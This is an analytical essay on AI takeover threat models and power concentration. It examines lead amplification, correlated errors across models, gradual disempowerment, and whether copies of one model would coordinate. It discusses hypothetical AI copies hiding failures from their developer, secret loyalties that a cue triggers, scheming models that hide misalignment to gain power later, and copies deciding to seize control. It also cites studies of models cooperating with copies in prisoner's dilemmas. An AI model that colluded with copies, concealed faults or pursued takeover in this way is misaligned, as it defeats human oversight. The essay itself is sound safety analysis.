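Of all the layers, state power is probably the most concentrated. The three leading developers belong to American companies, most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and officials in one branch of its government removed two leading models from the market in an evening. But they exercised only a veto. The government didn't take the weights, retrain the models or gain any instances that obeyed it. To use AI systems for a coup, a president would need to command them, which would require the developers to cooperate or be forced to.

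A veto could also help stop a misaligned model if officials noticed the problem in time. It would have little effect on a model that its developer used only internally with American staff, and none on weights that a Chinese company had already published.

### How a small lead could become a large one

The three leading developers are within months of one another, so none of them seems able to dominate now. Cotra argues that the same gap could matter much more if AI systems take over AI research. There may then be an *intelligence explosion*, or very rapid progress driven by AI systems improving AI systems, and a rival three months behind would be missing three months of that faster progress. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead, around the time AI systems match people at AI research, would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

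The arithmetic is simple. The gap in capability is the pace of progress multiplied by the lead in time. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of the trend, so a three-month lead is worth

$$14 \times \tfrac{3}{12} = 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

At ten times the pace, the same lead is worth

$$140 \times \tfrac{3}{12} = 35 \text{ points}.$$

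A gap of 3.5 points is about what separated GPT-6 Astra from the older GPT-5.6 when Astra launched. A gap of 35 points is slightly more than what separates the original GPT-4 of March 2023 from GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026.

The gap would widen gradually. One month after the leader sped up, its three-month lead would consist of two months of progress at the old pace and one at the new, or about 14 points. The gap would reach 35 points only if the fast progress lasted three months. The rival would then speed up too, and if progress later slowed for both, the gap would shrink. So the leader's advantage might be enormous but temporary, unless it used that time to make the advantage permanent or to slow the rival down.

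However, the index does not directly measure power. Epoch AI set its scale arbitrarily, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Equal steps on the scale should be equally impressive, but their practical value can vary a lot. When the index launched, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. If that relation held, a 35-point lead would mean seven doublings, or tasks 128 times as long, compared with about 1.6 times as long for a 3.5-point lead. Nobody knows whether the relation would hold so far outside the range in which Epoch AI observed it.

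Even at today's level, a model with a high score can have surprising weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two models at the top of the index real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The index also measures one model's ability and leaves out how many copies its owner can run, whether the owner has factories or an army, and whether anyone has to obey it. On 12 June, a letter caused Anthropic to lose the right to sell two of its models, even though it had some of the best in the world.

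AI progress has sped up before, but the speedup Epoch AI found was much smaller than tenfold. The best index score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, which would have raised the value of a three-month lead from roughly 2 points to 3.5. However, the change coincided with new training methods that taught models to reason at length.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and the company attributed an unusually strong recent model to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, seemed to give a different account.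 He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International.

Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI systems could be doing much of the research while the overall pace stays the same. The October report is stronger evidence because it rests on measurements rather than an interview remark. But it describes a period when people were still involved in most code changes, whereas Cotra's argument is about what happens when they no longer need to be. The report is therefore good evidence that leads are not yet growing in this way in late 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028.

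### Whether one party could hold most of the power

Barnett, who describes a rival scenario in which AI systems trade instead of attacking, starts from how power is usually distributed. Wealth among people, power among nations and revenue among businesses are all very unequal, with a few large holders and many small ones, but one party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. Barnett concludes that, before looking at any details, we should think it unlikely that a single AI agent or a unified group of them could take over the world.

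Current figures are nowhere near 80%. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours. A common pattern in unequal distributions is that the second-largest holder has half as much as the largest, the third has a third as much, and so on. With $n$ holders, the largest then has a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

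If sizes follow Zipf's law, with the second largest half the size of the largest, the third a third of its size, and so on, the largest of 200 countries has 17% of the total. The largest of ten companies has 34%, and the largest of three has only 55%. Ordinary inequality therefore doesn't give one actor control of the world, although this is less reassuring for AI than for countries because there are so few leading AI developers.

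A single company can monopolise a crucial technology. ASML, for example, is the only company that sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. It has not taken over anything, because it needs suppliers, customers and the permission of the Dutch government. This supports Barnett's view if a monopolist in AI would need other people in the same way.

The usual reply to Barnett's examples is that none of them involves labour that its owner can copy. A rich person or a large company has to hire workers, who cost more as they become scarce, and large organisations become hard to manage. The owner of a very capable AI system could instead run more copies of it, which would not need years of training and might be much easier to coordinate.

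Barnett's cases also don't involve explosive growth. 80,000 Hours describes how a company or country with a monopoly on the best AI might "outgrow the world". If it grew faster than everyone else for long enough, it would end up with more than 99% of all resources. A company that started with 1% of the world's wealth and grew 2% a year faster than the rest of the world would need about 300 years to reach 80%, which leaves plenty of time for rivals to copy it, governments to tax it and its founders' heirs to mismanage it. If its wealth doubled each year relative to everyone else's, it would need less than nine years. Barnett's cases all come from a world in which differences in growth are usually small, so they are limited evidence of what happens when the differences are huge.

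80,000 Hours itself calls the 99% calculation naive, because it assumes that the company keeps its monopoly throughout and that others keep selling it land, energy and materials while it overtakes them. Barnett anticipates the reply and, drawing on arguments by the researchers Paul Christiano, Katja Grace and Robin Hanson, doubts its main assumption, that one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left everything else behind. If Barnett is right, the old patterns remain a fair guide. The disagreement about reference classes is therefore largely about the speed of progress, and Google DeepMind's steady pace in October 2026 modestly supports Barnett's view.

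AI workers that can be copied still need computers to run on. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that the world could soon have nearly two billion AI agents if they ran on cheap models. If thousands of companies shared that workforce, power might remain about as unequal as before. To concentrate power, one party would need both a far better model and most of the hardware. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have leading models but rent their hardware, while Amazon and Microsoft have plenty of hardware but no leading model. Google has a good deal of both, including about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. An alliance between a leading developer and a large cloud company could quickly combine the two, as could a government that took control of both.

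## Whether control by many users would keep AI systems divided

If AI instances argue for whoever gave them the job in every lawsuit, election and price negotiation in a country, its AI systems will be about as divided as its people are. A tenant could ask an AI assistant to draft a complaint about the rent, for example, and the landlord could ask another instance of the same model to answer it. With AI systems this divided, it may hardly matter that so few companies train the best models. For a takeover, the tenant's and landlord's instances would have to drop their tasks and join forces, along with those working for rival political parties and armies, and nearly every user involved would have a reason to stop them.

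Users could also have AI systems that stop misaligned ones. A bank under attack from a runaway agent can use its own agents to find and fix the weakness being exploited, and other banks can do the same. A misaligned system would have to get past many defending systems controlled by different people. If this argument is convincing, it is a reason to give as many people as possible access to capable AI systems rather than restrict it.

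### The case for wide access

Since 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have defended "AI as Normal Technology", the view that AI is a tool people can keep under control. They argue that many proposed defences against superintelligence are dangerous because they concentrate power in companies and governments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that keeping AI out of the wrong hands is a brittle defence because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. A country that counts on nobody else having a powerful hacking model is unprepared if someone steals one. The theft matters much less if the country's hospitals and banks have already spent a year fixing their software with similar models.

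Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took a similar position in a 2023 essay. He proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and secure software, and favoured those that work without a central authority.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made a more political version of the argument. In April 2026 he promised to resist AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few" (Shubham, 2026, *AI should not concentrate power in a few hands*). By August he was also worried that the people who fear AI most might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and so help a few companies take charge (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). In September, Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman had named loss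 of control over AI alignment as one of the two, alongside concentrated power.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide access. It lets the public use its most powerful models but keeps the weights to itself. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare this access with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s.

### Instructing a model and shaping it

AI differs from electricity in an important way, because a developer's training affects how an assistant carries out every task, while a power station has no influence over what a farmer's pump does with the current.

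Users decide what each instance works on and whose side it argues, but the developer sets the dispositions that all the instances share. Suppose a tenant and a landlord use instances of the same model to dispute the rent. If training has left the model with a habit of concealing its mistakes, both instances will conceal theirs. The users' disagreement does not remove a fault that neither of them asked for or knows about. A secret loyalty would also be shared, and both instances would serve their users well until a cue triggered it.

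Users have some indirect influence on training, because they can switch to a better product and developers learn from their complaints. But this influence only corrects faults that users can see. A hidden fault doesn't drive customers away, and one that makes the assistant more persuasive may attract them.

So the number of users is a poor guide to the number of ways AI systems can go wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and warns that a flaw in one provider's model could quickly reach every application built on it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows a distinction from investment theory: if every agent runs its own model, faults stay local and average out as the number of agents grows, but adding agents doesn't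 help if they all run the same model.

### A worked example

Suppose each separately trained model has a 10% chance of hidden misalignment. The figure is invented to compare different arrangements.

In the first arrangement, a million people have a million assistants with nothing in common. About 100,000 of these will be misaligned, give or take a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 300.$$

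A faulty majority would need more than 500,000, over 1,300 standard deviations above the average. Written as a decimal, the probability would have more than 220,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

Now let the same million people use four independently trained models, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of use. Most use is faulty if the only faulty models are the largest and either the second or the third, or if any three or all four are faulty. The chance of this is

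$$2(0.1^2 \times 0.9^2) + 4(0.1^3 \times 0.9) + 0.1^4 = 0.0199,$$

or about 2%. (If exactly half of all use were enough, it would be 3.6%.) With a single model the chance is 10%, and it is also 10% with four models that always fail together. There are a million users in every case.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one model is misaligned | Chance that most use is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| A million independent assistants | Practically 100% | Practically zero |
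| Four independent models | 34% | 2% |
| Four models that fail together | 10% | 10% |
| One model | 10% | 10% |

The expected share of misaligned use is 10% in every row. Independence makes it more likely that at least one system is misaligned and less likely that most are. This reduces the danger if sound systems can contain the faulty ones, but increases it if one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, for instance by releasing an engineered virus.

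The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a more pessimistic version of this example, in which only 10% of superintelligent systems are aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is on people's side. If a large population of systems survives, a tenth of them will advocate for people, who might keep some influence as small states do in alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many systems are safer than one, though they accept that people could die as bystanders in wars between AI systems. Their argument relies on the law of large numbers, so it requires many independent systems. With four, there is a 66% chance ($0.9^4$) that none is aligned.

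### Whether different models fail independently

The 2% figure also holds only if the four models fail independently, and there is a good deal of evidence that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked at random among the three wrong options. Two models from the same company agreed slightly more often than other pairs. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

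Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer separately picked a language model at random to do the ranking, around 20% got none.

Some agreement is just what accuracy produces, since two models that are each right 90% of the time must often agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

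$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}},$$

which is zero for two models that agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The measure rose with accuracy, so the better models had more mistakes in common. Goel and colleagues couldn't establish why. Harder questions explained little of it, and the trend was stronger among models that developers had trained to follow instructions.

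Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the overlap into a number of independent opinions. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $r$, that number is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind would not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. By Kohli's figures, human annotators on three such datasets were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, so on this task, at least, AI systems are less divided than people.

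To see roughly how this changes the worked example, suppose there is a 39% chance that the four models are either all faulty or all sound, and a 61% chance that they are independent. The chance of a faulty majority is then 0.39 × 10% + 0.61 × 2%, or about 5%.

How much different models' errors overlap varies a lot by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some of the answers may have been in the training data. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that no model solved some of the open-ended mathematics and coding problems, but that all the models almost never failed the same multiple-choice question. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often a whole set of models fails at once.

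Buying AI systems from different companies isn't enough to make them independent. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading decisions and measured how similarly their choices departed from what prices alone would justify. The capability of two models predicted their similarity, while having the same provider made no significant difference. In a simulated market, AI traders brought prices closer to true values except when every trader read the same false commentary. In that case, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline when AI did all the trading. Separate users can therefore accidentally push their AI systems in the same direction by giving them the same news.

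Mixing models also helps little when one model has to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method it rose slightly.

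Careful selection can do somewhat better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose panels of five models by how differently the models construct their text. Voting by majority, these panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than panels of similar ability. Earlier work may also have exaggerated how alike models are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models give nearly uniform answers to creative requests. They found the evidence weaker than claimed, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, which gives users some power to make their assistants differ. But when Kohli varied the prompts, the nine judges were still worth about two.

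All of this evidence concerns wrong answers rather than hidden aims. Two models could misread the same sentence and still have quite different dispositions. The evidence on misconduct is thin and mixed. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counted deceptive, manipulative and colluding emails among AI agents running simulated businesses. Average rates varied little between developers (a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points) and much more between versions of one developer's models (about 10). By contrast, *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports that model families had opposite tendencies in two scenarios, one testing loyalty and the other self-preservation. Misconduct was common across developers in both studies, but it didn't always take the same form.

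Developers use similar training data and methods, so a flaw in a popular method could well produce similar misalignment in several companies' models. The chance in the example is therefore probably above 2%, but nobody has shown that it is close to 10%.

### Open weights and personal retraining

Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it as well as instruct it, which gives them some of the developer's power to shape it. Even if a million people did this, they would not fully recreate the million independent assistants, because each assistant would start from one of a few published models and keep any faults the retraining didn't remove. Full independence would require people to train their own models from scratch, which is becoming less realistic. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that more capable AI has so far required more data, computing power and electricity, so systems are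 moving into ever larger data centres, whereas computers in the 1970s were getting smaller.

Retraining can also introduce faults. Researchers who trained models on insecure computer code found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated conversations, and others got the same effect with medical and financial training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes follow-up work in which separately retrained models had similar patterns of internal activity linked to the misbehaviour. People who retrain their assistants at home, without a laboratory's tests, could therefore independently end up with similar faults. The similarity also allowed researchers to suppress the misbehaviour in one model with a pattern they had found in another.

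Even so, open weights weaken developers' control, because users have an alternative if their supplier turns hostile. But criminals can also retrain open models and remove the safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes these dangers seriously and rejects unconditional openness. Konwinski instead proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with the companies. This would add another organisation able to shape advanced models, which may matter more than adding a million people who can instruct them.

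Open models also add to the pressure to race. According to Wheatley, companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta argue that American developers should publish weights too, or risk losing customers to Chinese competitors. A developer whose rivals can build on free models has a shorter lead and less time to test a new model before releasing it.

Then there is the question of whether the public's AI systems would be good enough in time to defend anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two AI systems in which the first to become powerful attacks as soon as it can. It wins permanently if

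$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}.$$

The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. With that lag, an attack that took three months to prepare would succeed against defenders who relied on open models, even if they could put up a defence instantly. This model of attack and defence is very simple, with two systems and no bargaining, but it shows why wide access to older AI might not protect people from newer systems.

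### Cotra's two proposals

Cotra's rule that companies must sell outsiders any model they use internally would reduce that lag. Banks, rival companies and the police could then defend themselves with the same model the developer's staff use.

The rule would most affect the unreleased models that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI considered too unsafe to sell in November 2026. A company would have to release such a model or stop using it. Stopping would be safer, but a company that needed the model for its research might convince itself that releasing it was justified. Equal access to a model also wouldn't give users equal power, because the company could still run a million copies while a small bank could afford ten.

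Selling a model gives customers the right to instruct it, but if the model is misaligned, the sale also spreads the misalignment. Cotra's second proposal is that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company itself. A few developers would still shape the dispositions of most AI systems, but the proposal is meant to ensure that they choose ones the public can accept.

This works better against secret loyalties than against accidental misalignment. A company could follow the rule in good faith, train its model on the law and still produce a model that only appeared to respect the law. If every developer used the same training method to comply, they might all produce such models. An outside inspector, whom Cotra considers necessary for both proposals, would need ways to test a model's dispositions as well as check the company's paperwork.

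### Losing influence without a coalition

In their 2025 account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence even if every AI system faithfully served its own user and no coalition ever formed.

If one airline had managers approve each fare change while another let an AI agent respond to competitors within seconds, the first would lose money until it copied the second. Both would then let agents handle schedules, and later airport contracts and the choice of aircraft. The agents would obey their airline at every step, and the only pressure on managers to hand over decisions would be that airlines whose managers refused went out of business. After some years, the managers could still overrule the agents in principle, but they would no longer understand the business well enough to do it.

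Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in the economy, culture and the state, with each change making the others worse. Companies that needed few workers would have money to lobby governments, and governments that depended less on people's labour would have less reason to resist. AI systems would also produce more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions. People would still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices would have less effect.

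This is a problem for the user-control objection even if the objection is right about coalitions. Many of AI's users are companies and ministries, whose interests only partly match those of the people they affect. An agent that is fully loyal to an airline may not help the airline's passengers or former pilots. AI systems could be as divided as the world's organisations, and compete just as hard, and most people could still have little say in the outcome.

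Critics doubt that the process would go so far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that it could concentrate economic power, but argues that people would hold that power, since the owners of AI systems would still have far more money than the systems. Rich people would also keep control over culture, because even if AI systems supplied the films and news, people would decide which to pay for. This seems a good objection to the idea that everyone would lose influence, but it is less comforting to those who own nothing. The owners would also keep their wealth only if courts and governments continued to enforce their claims to it.

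Another objection, raised in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is that corrigible AI would solve the problem. A corrigible system helps people notice and correct its mistakes, and a strong version might warn the airline's managers that they were losing control. But the managers may already know this and carry on because their competitors are doing the same. Whether corrigibility helps the public also depends on whose corrections the system accepts.

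*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two such accounts, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that both assume technology progresses without interruption while people lose power. People might well interrupt it, because workers who lost their jobs would have years to vote, strike or demand new laws, whereas a sudden takeover would leave them no time. But they would have to act before their votes and labour lost most of their force, and against competitors who were profiting from the change.

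Even if every passenger had a loyal AI assistant, airline managers would not regain their authority, because an airline that ignored its managers would still have lower fares. A law requiring all airlines to keep people in charge of certain decisions would remove the competitive disadvantage of doing so, at least until a foreign airline not subject to the law began flying the same routes.

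## Whether copies of one model would act as one

A tenant's assistant and a landlord's assistant can be instances of the same model, with identical weights, while working for opposing sides. If such instances count as one agent, a misaligned model with a million instances is a single actor that can work in a million places at once. If they count as separate agents, they may be no more united than the residents of a large town, and premise 3, that the systems act together, needs a separate argument.

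Counting individuals is hard outside AI too. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that all grow from one root system. Felling one trunk wouldn't harm the rest, so the grove can be counted as many trees or as one organism. In *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit suggests that the individual in AI could be one conversation, one model, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through many updates. One set of weights can also support several characters, such as a polite assistant and a sneaky one. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for harm done by agents, adds that a "single" agent is often already a group of instances of several models.

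### What copies have in common

The risk of a takeover depends partly on whether instances share weights, a goal, information or a decision. They can share any one of these without the other three.

| What the instances share | Example in which they share only that |
|---|---|
| Weights | The tenant's and landlord's assistants have different clients, different documents and different next moves |
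| Goal | Two companies' models each solve half of a maths problem, and both earn a reward only if the whole answer is right |
| Information | Rival bidders' agents, running on different models, read the same auction catalogue and bid on different lots |
| Decision | Two drivers' assistants from different companies, one following traffic reports and the other the weather, choose the same road |

Training can give AIs with the same weights different goals. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a game in which one model plays red, blue and green, and training rewards each colour's moves by that colour's score. The three players have the same weights and see the same board, but they learn to pursue different goals. A training process could also have Claude and GPT take turns writing a single answer and reward them as if they were one player.

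Copies of a model can act as a coalition only if their decisions fit together. Shared weights make this more likely, but how much depends on the copies' goals and the information each has. For example, copies of an airline's model could all decide to wear down their customers without helping one another.

### Billions of von Neumanns

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a thought experiment about John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped develop the computer and the atomic bomb. In the scenario, AI consists of scans of von Neumann's brain instead of language models, and billions of copies of him run on servers around the world, doing people's work. The question is what would happen if the copies decided it would be better if they were in charge.

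One answer is that the copies would soon rule together, because each would know how the others think and could guess that they had reached the same conclusion. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues in detail for this kind of unity. Copies made from one saved state start with the same motives and loyalties. Experience would gradually change them, but copies that cared enough about their common aims could agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by fresh ones. A government could then staff its army, civil service and police with billions of copies whose loyalties never drifted. Shulman compares a copy that accepts deletion to a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times, provided other copies could carry on her projects.

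A participant in the LessWrong discussion gave the opposite answer, that the copies would not decide anything collectively. The participant argued that cooperation isn't trivial even with a near-copy of yourself, and that most copies would probably side with the people who had created them or worked with them most closely. After ten years at a bank in Tokyo, a copy of von Neumann might feel more loyal to its colleagues than to another copy at a Brazilian oil company. If von Neumann were more selfish, each copy would look after only itself.

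The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubted that copies would act as one so easily. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, so an organisation that keeps resetting them loses much of what they have learned. Hanson also pointed out that teams and firms share values much more than nations do, which suggests that sharing values gets harder as groups grow. He accepted that copies with the same training would coordinate somewhat better, but saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

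Language models fit Shulman's picture better than brain scans would. Ten years in Tokyo would change a brain, but a conversation usually doesn't change a model's weights, so every new instance starts from the same state and no one has to consent to a reset. Agents that run for months and keep their own notes are more like the copy in the bank.

### Goals about oneself and goals about the world

Whether copies of von Neumann would unite depends largely on what he wants. If he wants a particular professorship at Princeton, each copy wants it for itself, and only one can have it. The historical von Neumann also favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and a billion copies could all want that without conflict, because one war would satisfy them all.

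The professorship is a self-regarding goal, of the form "that I succeed". Philosophers call such goals *indexical*, because the word "I" refers to whoever is using it. The war is a world-regarding goal, of the form "that X happens". Copies with a world-regarding goal all rank outcomes $w$ by the same function $U(w)$, so a million copies of a model would all support the same goal. Copy $i$ with a self-regarding goal ranks outcomes by $u(w_i)$, where $w_i$ is what happens to copy $i$. These rankings can conflict even though $u$ is the same in every copy, because each copy's goal has a different beneficiary.

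A copy of the airline's model that cares only about its own queue of complaints has a self-regarding goal. If it instead wanted complaints closed in any queue, it would have a reason to help the other copies when its own queue was empty. Copies with self-regarding goals could still work together, but they would have to bargain as strangers do.

Copies that share a goal about the world, rather than about themselves, can still disagree about how to achieve it. One copy might conclude that it was time to seize control, while another that had read the security logs concluded that it was too early. But neither would gain from deceiving the other, so they could resolve the disagreement by sharing their information.

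The goals don't have to be identical, either. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers models that hide their misalignment during training in order to gain power later. If AI values are similar by default, such a model could work for a later model's takeover without having to pass on its own goals. The models' values might only need to be much closer to one another than to human values.

### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

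Even selfish copies might cooperate, depending on how they make decisions. Suppose two instances of one model have hidden the same failure from their developer. The developer questions them separately and offers extra computing time to an instance that informs on the other. Each wants computing time only for itself. The table shows the hours that copy A and then copy B would get. The numbers are those of the standard game in Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

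| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A informs** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects, and it holds fixed everything that the act can't influence. A can't influence B, who is in another room. If B stays silent with probability $p$, A can expect

$$\text{silent: } 2p \qquad\qquad \text{inform: } 3p + (1-p) = 2p + 1.$$

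Informing yields one more hour than not informing, whatever $p$ is. B reasons the same way, so both inform, and each gets one hour instead of the two they would have gotten if neither had informed.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news. If A and B are exact copies and receive exactly the same inputs, they will do the same thing, so only two of the four outcomes can happen. A's silence would prove that B is silent too and would be worth two hours, while informing would be worth one. *Functional decision theory* also recommends silence, because it treats A as choosing the result of a calculation that both copies are running.

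In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) defends cooperation with a version of the case in which two identical AI systems sit in identical simulated rooms, light-years apart, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too, so either can make any sentence appear on the other's board by writing it on its own board. Carlsmith thinks a system that ignored this and betrayed its copy would clearly be making a mistake, though he is unsure which theory should replace causal decision theory. A defender of causal decision theory can answer that A cannot affect B's choice and that, whatever B chooses, A gets an extra hour by informing.

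The dispute disappears if the copies have a world-regarding goal, such as maximizing the total hours the two of them receive. The total is 4 hours if both stay silent, 3 if one informs, and 2 if both inform. Staying silent adds an hour whatever the other copy does, so it is the better choice even under causal decision theory.

### Copies that are only nearly alike

Real instances rarely have identical inputs, and most models choose their words partly at random. Kundu and colleagues extend the reasoning to such cases with a similarity $b$ between 0 and 1. Suppose both copies are inclined to inform, and A considers staying silent instead. With probability $b$, B makes the same switch, and otherwise B still informs. A's silence is then worth $2b$ hours, compared with the 1 hour that A gets if both inform, so A should stay silent if

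$$2b > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad b > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If mutual silence were worth 5 hours each, a similarity of just over 20% would be enough.

A plot is harder to keep secret when it involves more instances. Suppose it needs the silence of 100 other instances, and each is 99% likely to follow A's choice. If their departures are independent, the chance that all of them stay silent is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 1,000 others, it is less than one in 20,000. A shared flaw in training, or anything else that affected many copies in the same way, would make the departures less independent and raise the chance that all of them stay silent.

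Some current models do reason like this. Kundu and colleagues told nine models to maximise their own points in the game and gave them a figure for how similarly the other player made decisions. Without the figure, eight of the nine almost always defected, the equivalent of informing. With it, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity was 80%, and it stopped cooperating at higher levels. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players.

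The source of the similarity figure had less influence on the models' choices. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when they were told the figure came from comparing random coin tosses, which can't help predict how another player will behave. A false claim of similarity could therefore lead some models to cooperate with an unfamiliar player.

The models' cooperation depended on how well they could predict the other player. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy. Agents may not need to be told about the similarity. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, found that agents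 which planned ahead settled into stable cooperation. Their explanation is that an agent works out whether its partner behaves as it does, then treats its own decision as evidence of the partner's.

These games are played for points, and a model that cooperates in them might still inform on a copy in a real investigation. But the results cast doubt on the hope that selfish copies will reliably betray one another. Kundu and colleagues also cite an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

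### Barnett's objections

Barnett, whose rival scenario has AI systems trading instead of attacking, denies that advanced systems will all be copies of one model. He argues that competing projects will train their own models and that each developer's later tuning will add more variety. Competing projects do exist, but the relevant copies are the many instances of each project's own model.

Models also remain similar in many ways after tuning. According to *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, models with a common training history are more likely to share problems such as scheming, and might have similar misaligned goals. Even separately trained models gave more similar answers than people did when Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and about 300 people to name things such as a city or a colour. With no reward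 for matching, two instances of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, two different models 36% and two people 14%. Diversity between developers therefore weakens the case that AIs would act as one, but doesn't eliminate it.

Barnett's second objection is that each copy may have goals concerning itself, so even identical models would have different goals. This seems to me his strongest reply, and ordinary training gives it some support.

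Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it. The actions within one task usually share a reward, which actions in other tasks do not affect. A model trained this way could learn to care only about succeeding at its current task. An instance with that aim would have little reason to help its copies, or to want power next year, long after its task has ended.

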